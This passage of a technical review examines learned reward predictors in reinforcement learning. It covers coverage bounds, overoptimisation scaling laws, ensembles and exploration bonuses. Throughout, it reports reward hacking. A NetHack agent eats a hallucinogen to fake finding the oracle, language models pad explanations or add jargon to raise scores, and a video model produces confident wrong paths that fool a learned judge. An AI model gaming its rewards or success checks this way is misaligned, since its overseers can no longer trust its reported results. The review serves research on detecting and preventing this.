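In some runs, human contractors labelled the clips instead of the program. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but their labels show that they also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. They probably meant to encourage the agent, but their labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

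Other well-meant labels also backfired. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, contractors penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they valued hitting the ball above scoring points, so an agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then hitting an easy one after the restart. Human labels led to better play than the program's labels only in *Beamrider*.

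Ordinary labelling mistakes also contributed. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added mistakes to the program's labels at similar rates, performance barely changed in most games but fell significantly in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

These traps formed even though the feedback was online. More comparisons can correct a predictor that has learned the wrong thing from the labels, but they don't help if the labels themselves favour the wrong behaviour. Short clips probably made this problem harder to notice, since 1.7 seconds of movement toward a wall looks much the same on the first attempt and the thousandth.

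None of these agents received an environment reward, so the results show what happens when an agent optimizes predicted reward alone. A sparse reward would have corrected some of the failures. Suppose that a normal episode earns 10 from the task and 10 from the predictor, while an exploit earns 0 from the task and 60 from the predictor. If the predictor's reward is weighted by β, the exploit earns more in total only when 60β > 10 + 10β, or β > 0.2. If the agent later improves the exploit until it earns 600 from the predictor, the threshold falls to about 0.017. A fixed weight that was safe early in training can therefore become unsafe later.

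The passive agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* is a harder case. If it had already learned to collect keys, staying still would have lost it task reward. Before it learned to do so, it would have received no task reward whether it moved or not.

### Three late failures with a composite reward

An agent trained on both rewards can get worse late in training by exploiting the predictor's errors, as in the frozen Atari runs. It can also neglect the task because an accurate predicted reward outweighs it, as in the loop of opening and closing a door. Or it can use skills learned from the predicted reward to fool the environment's own test for success. The measurements look different in each case:

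| Failure | Predicted reward | Environment reward | What a person sees in the episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the predictor | Rises | Falls or stalls | High-scoring behaviour that isn't progress |
| Neglecting the task | Rises | Falls or stalls | Sensible behaviour that never finishes the task |
| Fooling the success check | Rises or stays high | Rises | Successes that aren't real |

Motif's agents used a hallucinogen to falsely pass the success check in *NetHack*'s oracle task, which inflated their success rate. Klissarov and colleagues inspected the play and found that the agents almost never went past the first level, far above where the oracle lives.

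The agent had instead learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. Hallucination in *NetHack* makes monsters look like other characters, so the agent looked for a monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster would look like the oracle. The environment checks only whether a nearby character looks like the oracle, so it recorded a success.

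Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. The predicted reward taught agents to fight and stay alive, and the task reward then led them to use those skills to exploit the faulty check. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases like this, where rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own lead to unacceptable behaviour when combined.

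Reducing the mixing weight after the first success probably wouldn't have helped, because the environment also rewarded the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues reported two changes that removed the exploit. They reworded the language model's prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning, and the new agents learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. They also changed the task so that success counted only when the agent wasn't hallucinating.

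The modified task is the more dependable fix because it blocks this exploit whatever the predictor rewards, although it doesn't block any others. The reworded prompt also worked, but a designer could not have predicted from the wording which version would lead to hallucination. Testing the rewording on the score task wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it made no significant difference there.

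### How far optimisation can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as optimisation increases. They worked with language models and, to avoid the cost of human labels, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller predictors on 90% of the pairs, optimised against those predictors, and tracked the gold score.

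They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed:

- Best-of-n selection: R = d·(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss (this β is unrelated to the mixing weight). For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results with n up to 60,000.

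Larger predictors had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at nearly the same distance.

Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point is a common safeguard. In these experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It mainly stopped the policy sooner, much as ending training early would have. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

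Later work asks how the safe distance depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as choosing among many options with normally distributed true values, using M noisy comparisons and a KL limit of K. They prove that the largest possible gain grows roughly as:

√min(K, log M)

Once K is well above log M, the amount of feedback limits the gain, and moving the policy further from its starting point only gives it more chances to exploit the predictor's errors. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of M, adding feedback raises it slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

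Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score reached with each predictor fitted √log M far better than √M or M, but it fitted log M almost as well, so the data mainly show that the benefit of feedback grows very slowly. The experiments tested selection and reweighting of sampled answers, not a full run of reinforcement learning.

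A game agent may behave differently from the language models in these two studies, which started out producing reasonable answers and were kept near them by a small KL limit. An agent that starts by acting at random has to move far from its first policy to succeed at all, so the same limit would prevent it from learning the task.

### Which errors do the damage

Gold models are themselves learned approximations. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter language model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the researchers could compute which features decided the outcome. The true reward is high when the explanation cites those features and no others.

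They then degraded this reward in several ways and trained a model on each version for 150 steps. Before this training, the true score on unseen access-control programs was 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | Reward in training at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Computed with one access rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
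| Language model extracts the cited features | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| 5% random errors in reading each feature | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| 30% random errors in reading each feature | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the deciding features are cited | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks that the cited features settle the decision | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The rewards in the last two rows never penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation cited eight features when three had decided the outcome. In the first run, the reward in the last row averaged 0.940 on unseen cases, while the true score fell to 0.667.

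The reward that checked only the decision failed differently, because every answer soon earned full marks. With no differences in score to learn from, 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. Random errors wasted part of the signal. The reward with a missing rule gave scores that were far too high or too low, but it mostly preserved the ranking of the answers and did no measurable harm.

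Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality, then measured how often each degraded reward ranked the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. At the same rate of ranking errors, rewards that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, which fits the evidence from games that false positives are worse than false negatives.

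The damage was smaller in other setups. Compared with training on the exact reward, training on the reward in the last row lowered performance by 0.218 in the original experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repetitions with different models and software. Performance was lower in all ten repetitions, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. The experiments degraded these rewards deliberately, so their errors may be simpler than those of a network trained on feedback.

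### A learned judge against a computed reward

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, provide a direct comparison between learned and computed rewards. They trained a video model to solve a maze by generating a video of an object moving through it. One reward came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model asked to judge whether the video solved the maze. The computed rewards came from a program that tracked the object's path and compared it with the shortest one. The results are for regular grid mazes:

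| Training | Follows the shortest path exactly | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| Learned judge | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Sparse computed reward, exact path only | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Dense computed reward, with credit for partial progress | 61.1% | 75.0% |

Training with the learned judge made the model worse than before. The model learned to show confident movement along plausible but wrong paths, and the judge rewarded that movement because it looked purposeful. In one published example, the judge gave the maximum score to a video with visible glitches.

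Liu and colleagues describe the benefit of the sparse reward as limited, but their figures show a gain of 25 percentage points, compared with 27.8 for the dense reward. The model already solved a third of the mazes at the start, which made the sparse reward easier to learn from. Without the earlier supervised training, the model stayed at 0% even with the dense reward.

The experiment replaced the task reward with the judge's score instead of adding the two, and the judge had not been trained on feedback about mazes. The result therefore shows the danger of relying on an untested judge, but it doesn't show the effect of adding a small reward from a trained predictor.

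Computed rewards can also be exploited. A video model can earn reward for a correct path by removing maze walls in later frames, much as Motif's agent earned reward by hallucinating the oracle. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues included a term in the dense reward that penalises changes to the maze.

### Detecting the divergence

The most useful precaution is to record predicted and environment reward separately, because their sum can rise while one of them falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a 476-step training run on legal reasoning in which the problem was visible within the first tenth. Between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. By the end, the model was writing longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

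Before the first success, a sparse environment reward stays at zero, so it gives no such warning. Until then, designers need another measure of progress that the agent isn't trained on, such as the number of rooms visited or the deepest level reached.

Such measures remain useful after success. In the oracle task, plots of both rewards would have looked good, but a plot of dungeon depth would have shown agents "finding" the oracle without leaving the first level.

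People should also watch episodes, starting with those that have the highest predicted reward, because overestimates collect there. In the three-output example, a random sample of 50 ordinary outputs would miss the overrated one 36% of the time, while sorting 1,000 outputs by score would put about 20 copies of it at the top. Episodes counted as successful need a separate check, since a faulty success test can make them look better than they are.

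### Getting new labels during training

Collecting new labels as the agent changes is the remedy with the best support in games, because of the contrast between frozen and online predictors in Atari. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate the benefit for language models. If researchers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new predictor before each one, the final gold score rises by:

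β·d·log k

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The researchers didn't test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

New labels help only if the labeller can recognise the exploit. The contractors' reward pits persisted despite online feedback, and in an earlier experiment, a robotic hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The labels also have to arrive in time. In the Atari runs with human annotators, a batch arrived about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps between batches.

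### Cautious ensembles

Another remedy is to train several predictors on the same feedback and give the agent a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. For example, five predictors might score two events as follows:

| Event | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Standing in an odd corner | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

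One predictor's mistake makes the agent prefer the corner to the door when it uses the average score, but it prefers the door when it uses the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which ensembles and similar cautious methods reduced overoptimisation in language models, including a paper whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

The method fails when all the predictors make the same mistake, which is likely when the labels they share are wrong. An ensemble trained on the contractors' comparisons would probably have agreed on the reward pits. Ibarz and colleagues tried ensembles for a different purpose, choosing which clips to send for labelling, and found no improvement over random choice.

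Taking the lowest score also makes exploration harder in sparse-reward tasks. Predictors tend to disagree most about unfamiliar situations, so the lowest score removes reward from many of the places the agent needs to explore. A novelty bonus could make up for some of that loss. Designers could also start with the average score and switch to the lowest once the agent succeeds regularly, when it needs less exploration and has had more time to find the predictors' errors. None of the experiments described here tested that schedule.

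## What data must the predictor have seen to generalise?

A reward predictor needs training data from the states that lead to success and from the states the agent visits while it trains on the predictor's scores. Coverage is how well the data represent those states. A dataset can include a state and still cover it poorly if that state makes up a much smaller share of the data than of the agent's later experience. In a sparse-reward task, data from states near success are the hardest to collect.

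### The coverage ratio

Let d_D(s) be the share of the training data that comes from state s, and let d_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in s. The coverage ratio for s is d_π(s) / d_D(s). Let C be the largest coverage ratio over all the states π visits.

Now let e(s) be the size of the predictor's error in state s, meaning the gap between its score and the score a perfect predictor would give. The average error that the policy meets is:

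Σ d_π(s)·e(s) = Σ [d_π(s) / d_D(s)]·d_D(s)·e(s) ≤ C·Σ d_D(s)·e(s)

The equality comes from multiplying and dividing by d_D(s), and the inequality comes from replacing every ratio with the largest one. The policy's average error is therefore at most C times the average error on the data.

For example, suppose a predictor is exactly right everywhere except in one state, where its error is 5. That state makes up 0.1% of the data, so it adds only 0.005 to the average error there, and a test on held-out data would barely register it. The effect on a policy depends on how long the policy spends in that state:

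| Share of the policy's time in the state | Coverage ratio | Average error the policy meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 2.5 |

If the predictor overestimates a state's reward, training moves the agent down the table. If the state is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, though the predictor may still score the state correctly by generalising from similar ones.

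A short extension shows which policies the data have to cover. Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward and Ĵ(π) its predicted average reward. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that maximises predicted reward. The reward lost by using π̂ is:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest predicted reward. The loss is therefore at most the predictor's underestimates along the best policy's path plus its overestimates along the learned policy's path. If ε is the average error on the data, the loss is at most (C* + Ĉ)·ε, where C* and Ĉ are the largest coverage ratios of the best and learned policies. This bound applies when the agent trains on predicted reward alone, as it effectively does before its first success.

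Data from good play lower C*, but collecting more of it in advance may not lower Ĉ, because π̂ is unknown until training produces it. For example, the frozen predictors that failed in Atari came from successful runs, so they had been trained on plenty of good play.

### How low the error would have to be

By the same inequality, a low average test error is only weak evidence that the predictor will generalise. If the average error is 0.01, the error on a state that makes up 0.1% of the data could be as high as 10. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 when both ratios are 500, the average error on the data must be below 0.0001.

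Fluri and colleagues study this gap in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They prove that a low enough error on the data guarantees a low loss, but that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy can receive high predicted reward and perform badly. Penalties that keep the policy near its starting point do not generally remove the problem. These are worst-case results, like the bound above, and an actual predictor may do much better.

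### The circular difficulty

A predictor needs data from states near success to score them accurately, but designers add the predictor because the agent cannot reach those states.

In the corridor of 20 choices, random play covers the later positions very poorly. Each position appears half as often as the one before, so position 15 makes up about 1 in 33,000 of the positions in the data. A policy that walks the whole corridor spends a twentieth of its steps there, so the coverage ratio is about 1,600. At position 20, the ratio is over 50,000.

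The difficulty shrinks if the data come from a better agent. If the agent has learned the first ten choices and still guesses after that, position 15 makes up about 1 in 350 of its positions, and the ratio falls to about 18. So at first the predictor only has to be accurate slightly beyond where the agent can reach, but designers have to keep adding data as the agent gets further along the corridor.

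The labels can also be uninformative, which Ibarz and colleagues list among the weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. Random exploration produces clips with little variety, so a person comparing them can convey very little. The program that labelled most of their Atari clips also had to rate two clips as equal when neither contained any points.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first batch of 500 comparisons covered 25,000 steps of play, and all 6,800 comparisons in a full run covered 340,000. If the agent found the first key only as often as a random agent does, the first batch would probably never show it finding the key, and the full set would show it about once.

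### What demonstrations changed

This fits what Ibarz and colleagues found in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where agents trained from comparisons alone did not make progress. In *Hero*, more comparisons did not help without demonstrations. In *Q\*bert*, agents with demonstrations did better after about 1,100 comparisons than agents without them did after 6,800.

Performance improved significantly with only 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, and with 50% the scores were similar to those with the full set. At 15 steps a second, one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* is about four minutes of expert play. Labelling 6,800 pairs takes about nine hours at the rate the paper assumes.

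The table shows the three hard-exploration games. The agent scores come from full runs that also used automatic labels. The last column gives the result of the same learning algorithm when it was given the game's own reward.

| Game | Expert play | Expert's average score | Agent with learned reward | Agent with game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero* | 37 minutes | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
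| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 20 minutes | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Private Eye* | 12 minutes | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored less than a tenth of what the expert did, but it didn't do much better with the game's own reward, so the predictor can't account for most of the shortfall. In *Hero*, the agent scored three times as much with the game's reward as with the predictor's, so the predictor was probably the main limit.

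Demonstrations could help by bringing the agent to new places or by giving the predictor better data, and the experiments offer some evidence on each. The agent imitated the expert at the start and kept the expert's episodes in memory throughout training. When the researchers gradually removed the pressure to imitate, performance fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The agent evidently still needed the expert's demonstrations to reach places where its own play could produce informative clips.

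The system added automatic labels to the predictor's training data by pairing each clip from the agent's early play with a random demonstration clip and recording the demonstration as better. A first batch of 500 comparisons, with two clips each, gave 1,000 more without extra human labelling. These labels improved results in all three hard-exploration games. In *Private Eye*, an agent trained on comparisons without them did worse than one trained by imitation alone.

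Asking for comparisons between two demonstration clips, which was meant to cover more states, made no difference. One likely reason is that two clips of expert play often contain no points, so the program would have labelled them equal. Automatic labels always rank one clip above the other, though sometimes wrongly. In *Breakout* they were wrong often enough to hurt performance, because the expert never used the best strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

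A learned predictor is attractive because a labeller can prefer one clip over another before either contains a reward, for instance when the agent is nearer the key, which a program that only compares points can't do. Ibarz and colleagues tested human labellers only together with demonstrations, so their evidence that comparisons alone fail covers only labels that were themselves sparse. Motif and ONI got past the early sparse stage in *NetHack* because a language model could judge events that the task did not reward. Such judgements can also mislead the agent, and some of the human labels in Atari trapped it.

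Coverage can also fail in ways that a person would not notice. The researchers blanked out the on-screen score in the demonstrations and in the agent's own play, but at one point the two masks were slightly misaligned. This misalignment reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations, because the network treated the expert's frames and the agent's frames as different kinds of image. The failure was in the agent's network rather than the predictor, but a predictor that takes the same frames as input could have the same weakness.

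### How much data Motif needed

Motif's dataset came from agents at many skill levels. Klissarov and colleagues assume only that it has "sufficient coverage", not that any of the agents played well, and they tested how much of the data they could remove.

The researchers labelled every observation with the final score of its episode, then filtered the 500,000 pairs in two ways. One filter removed all pairs with scores above a cap. The other removed those with the lowest and highest scores to make the data less diverse. They trained a new predictor on the remaining pairs, then trained an agent on both the predictor's reward and the environment's reward.

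| Observations kept | Pairs left | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500,000 | Full |
| Middle 90% of scores | about 405,000 | Minimal drop at most |
| Middle 70% | about 245,000 | Minimal drop at most |
| Middle 50% | about 125,000 | Minimal drop at most |
| Middle 30% | about 45,000 | Collapse |
| Episodes up to 700 points | about 100,000 | Minimal drop at most |
| Episodes up to 400 points | A few tens of thousands | Collapse |

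The figures for the middle ranges are estimates. A pair is kept only if both its observations are, so keeping the middle 30% leaves about 0.3², or 9%, of the pairs. The estimates roughly match the paper, which reports about 100,000 pairs for the last settings that worked and a few tens of thousands for those that failed.

Each cut reduces both the number of pairs and their variety, so either could have caused the collapse. If the predictor still trained for ten passes, using 9% of the pairs would also mean 9% of the training steps, which may be too few for a network that learns to read text from single characters. Training on a random sample of 45,000 pairs from the full range of scores would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test. The agents also received the game's score as a fairly dense reward, so the ablation doesn't establish how much data a sparse task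 needs.

Surprisingly, though, the predictor worked without any data from episodes above 700 points. Agents trained with Motif sometimes scored twice as much as the agents that had produced its data, so they must have spent time in situations that the data rarely included. The predictor probably worked there because its only input is the message. An agent on a deep level may be in a state that no earlier agent reached, but "You find a hidden door." is the same text there as on the first level.

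In terms of the bound, what counts is how often each input to the predictor occurs, not how often each state does. If many states s produce the same message m, then:

d_π(m) = Σ d_π(s) ≤ C·Σ d_D(s) = C·d_D(m)

Both sums run over the states that produce m, so grouping states by message never raises the largest coverage ratio and can lower it greatly. Suppose the data contain nothing from level 5, but a certain message makes up 0.2% of the data and 0.5% of what the new agent sees. The ratio on level 5 is infinite if we count by state but 2.5 if we count by message.

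A predictor that sees only the game's messages can't distinguish between states that produce the same message. "You descend the stairs." gets the same score whether the agent is strong enough for the next level or about to die there. More data can't correct this error, because the necessary information isn't in the input. A predictor that takes images as input has more information, but every new room is a new input.

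### Learning from 1% of the labels

A predictor that generalises well can also handle inputs that were never labelled. This probably explains why ONI's classifier still worked with 1% of the labels on the oracle task, while ONI's lookup table, which needs an exact match, did not.

Zheng and colleagues also tried keeping 10% of the labels, but they report the lookup table's sharp drop only at 1%, which would be about 8,000 labels in a run of typical size.

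One advantage of the lookup table is that missing labels cause only false negatives. But with 99% of the labels gone, it misses too many rewards for the remaining ones to guide the agent. The classifier can recover many of the missing rewards because it can generalise from a label on "You kill the newt!" to similar messages such as "You kill the jackal!" This generalisation will also produce some false positives, though apparently not enough to matter here.

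### Variety can make coverage worse

A reward predictor can fail to learn from many different observations if its training data excludes repeats. Zheng and colleagues tested two ways of storing data for ONI's ranking model, which learns from pairs of messages. One version stored every message the agent saw, including repeats. The other stored each distinct message once, about 70,000 in total, and drew pairs from them at random. The version without repeats failed to learn.

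The coverage ratio offers a simple explanation. Most *NetHack* screens have no message, so the blank message makes up 80% to 90% of what the agent sees, but it is only one entry in a list of 70,000 distinct messages. Its ratio is therefore around 60,000. Zheng and colleagues likewise suggest that the model saw too few comparisons involving the most common messages to score them reliably.

The running mean in ONI's ranking model may explain how one badly covered input, the blank screen, ruined the whole reward. ONI's episodic count should have stopped the agent from collecting much reward for blank screens, even if the model overrated them. But overrating them would also raise the running mean, which ONI calculates over the agent's experience and subtracts from every score. If 85% of that experience is blank and the model scores a blank screen too high by 1, the mean rises by 0.85 and every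 other message's score falls by that much. Many useful messages could then fall below the cut-off and produce no reward.

The dataset needs enough labels for common inputs, because the agent encounters them constantly, and some for rare inputs, because they may be steps toward success. Sampling in proportion to the agent's experience provides the common inputs but is slow to provide the rare ones.

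### Feedback at the start or throughout

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) directly compared predictors trained on early feedback with predictors that kept receiving it. Its system, the direct predecessor of the Atari system with demonstrations, also trained the agent on predicted reward alone.

One variant took all its comparisons from the beginning of training, while the standard version spread them throughout. The labeller was a program that preferred the clip with more true reward. Each robot simulation used 700 comparisons and five runs, and each Atari game used 5,500 comparisons and three runs.

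Training the predictor only on feedback collected at the start worked poorly. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the agent visiting different states as it learns. The predictor captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

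Limited coverage in the training data could explain the *Pong* result. An untrained agent misses the ball often and rarely beats its opponent, so early clips contain many lost points and few won ones. A predictor trained on them can learn to penalise losing points without learning to reward winning them. An agent that never loses a point then avoids the learned penalty, but it spends its time in long rallies that hardly appear in the data.

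The standard version collected many comparisons at the start and then collected them at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps taken. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a balance between having a good predictor early and adapting it later. The Atari system of Ibarz and colleagues used a similar schedule for the 6,300 comparisons that followed its first batch. The schedule's formula places nearly half of them in the first 10 million of 50 million steps.

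Human contractors labelled at uneven rates, which could concentrate their labels in narrow parts of the state space. Christiano and colleagues give this as one possible reason why human labels in Atari often worked only about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. Labelling mistakes and disagreements between contractors are other possible reasons, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the three.

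Labelling the agent's recent experience keeps Ĉ low because the labelled data change with the agent's behaviour. It does much less to keep C* low. If the agent has never been near the goal, no amount of labelling its recent experience will provide data from there. This weakness showed in *Montezuma's Revenge* but not in *Pong*, because points come often in *Pong*.

### Exploring where predictors disagree

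Designers can also reward the agent for visiting states where the predictor lacks data. If several predictors train on the same comparisons from different random starting weights, their predictions tend to agree on states similar to the training data and differ on other states. Christiano and colleagues used this disagreement to choose which clips to label, but this method can only select clips of states the agent has already visited, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

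Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the disagreement into a reward. Their method, RUNE, trains three predictors and gives the agent:

r_total = mean of the three scores + β_t·(standard deviation of the three scores)

β_t = β₀·(1 − ρ)ᵗ

The bonus's weight started at β₀ = 0.05 and decayed at a rate ρ between 0.001 and 0.00001, so it halved every 700 to 70,000 steps. The bonus also shrinks because, once the agent has visited an uncertain state, clips from that state can go to the labeller, and the new labels reduce the disagreement between the predictors.

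RUNE limits each predictor's score to between −1 and 1, so the bonus for disagreement among predictors is always below 0.06 per step. Suppose the predictors score a familiar position at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and an unfamiliar one at −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The unfamiliar position gets a bonus of about 0.03, but its average score is 0.13 against 0.23 for the familiar one, so its total is still lower. A bonus this small can decide between options with similar predicted rewards, but it won't draw the agent far from behaviour that the predictors already rate highly.

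Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns from comparisons, and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows average success rates over five runs for two limits on the number of comparisons.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE + RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 100% |
| | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
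| | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
| | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Close a door | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 94% | 100% |
| | 500 | 86% | 99% |

Halving the budget lowered average performance over the six tasks by about 7 points for PEBBLE and about 2 points for PEBBLE with RUNE. Agents also learned faster with RUNE than with three novelty bonuses that did not use the feedback, although those bonuses improved on PEBBLE too. On the door-opening task, RUNE's predictors ended up closer to the true reward on states from random play. This is the most direct sign that the bonus improved the predictor's data and not only the agent's exploration.

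The individual differences are uncertain because a single run can produce a gap of 20 points. Several of the 80% averages have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four complete successes and one complete failure would give. The consistent direction of the differences across tasks is better evidence than any one row.

The labeller was again a program that compared clips by the benchmark's dense reward, so nearly every pair could produce an informative label, wherever the agent went. In a task with sparse labels, RUNE could lead the agent to an uncertain state and collect a comparison between two clips without reward, and the label would show only that the clips were equal.

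RUNE's optimism about uncertain states conflicts with the cautious ensembles that designers use against overoptimisation, which score each state by the lowest prediction. Both approaches start from the fact that scores in unfamiliar states are unreliable. Optimism makes sense only while new feedback is arriving, because sending the agent to those states is a good way to find mistakes that a labeller will soon correct. If the predictor is frozen, the agent is rewarded for going where the scores are least reliable, and no correction follows.

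### Optimistic labels on old data

For some tasks, designers already have recordings of behaviour from the same environment, but without rewards. For example, they may have logs of a robot arm's movements from earlier tasks. These recordings can cover states that the agent would take a very long time to find by itself.

*Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li et al., 2023) introduced ExPLORe, a method for using such data. It trains a reward model on the agent's own experience of the new task, then uses the model to fill in the missing rewards in the old recordings. The method makes these labels deliberately optimistic by raising them above the model's predictions for states the agent has not yet visited. The agent trains on the recordings and its new experience together.

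Suppose a recording shows a route to a distant room. The agent has never been there, so the room gets an optimistically high label, and the agent can learn the route from the recording before travelling it. If the agent arrives and finds nothing, the real reward of zero enters its experience and the room's label falls. The reported results include fast exploration in several sparse-reward tasks, including mazes and simulated robot manipulation.

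This avoids part of the circular difficulty, because it needs recordings of how to reach places but no feedback on which of them are good. Those recordings must still include paths that pass near the goal. The model also can't detect partial progress toward a goal the agent hasn't reached, because its feedback comes from the task reward rather than from people or a language model.

### Features that always occur together

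A predictor can fail even when its data contain every relevant feature, if some of those features always appear together. Suppose a key lies on the right side of a room. In the data, the agent is on the right in all 500 clips where it holds the key and on the left in all 500 where it doesn't. A predictor that rewards holding the key and one that rewards standing on the right would fit these clips equally well. Both would also score perfectly on held-out clips from the same source.

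Training an agent on the wrong rule would quickly expose it, because the agent could walk to the right and stay there. The state "on the right without the key" never appears in the data, so its coverage ratio is infinite, even though many clips show the agent on the right and many show it without the key. A few dozen comparisons between agents on the right with and without the key would help more than thousands more clips like the original ones.

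In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues (2022) found that predictors could have very low error on test comparisons and still produce poor policies, because training on the predicted reward led the agent to states unlike those in the data. The problem was worse when irrelevant features correlated with the preferences, labels were noisy, or observations left out part of the state.

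The data must also show how much rewards differ in size. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a labeller gives the same answer when comparing rewards of 10 and 11 as when comparing 10 and 100. To learn that 100 is much larger, the predictor needs pairs that link the two through intermediate rewards, and random sampling may not supply them. In *Seaquest*, where the player shoots enemies and rescues divers, the predictor never captured how much more it is worth to bring a full group of divers to the surface, which was part of the reason agents did not learn to resurface. The data could have included both these rescues and less valuable events but lacked the comparisons needed to learn their relative value.

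### Testing on unfamiliar states

The usual test is to hold back a random part of the labelled data, as Motif did with a fifth of its pairs, and measure the predictor's error on it. This measures ε, the average error on the data in the bound, but not the coverage ratio. A predictor could pass the test even if the corridor's last ten positions were missing from both the training and test sets.

A more useful test uses states from outside the training distribution, since the Crafter predictors looked precise on expert play but hindered agents. Results should also be reported separately for each setting, because accuracy in the *RoboReward* tests varied so widely between robots and scenes that an overall average is a poor guide to accuracy on a new robot.

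If labels arrive during training, designers can test whether the predictor's data covers the newest policy with almost no extra work. Each new batch of comparisons uses clips from that policy, so they can check how many the current predictor gets right before adding the batch to the training data. If accuracy falls on new batches but stays high on the old held-out set, the agent is behaving in ways the data doesn't cover, and the designers should collect more labels before training the agent further.
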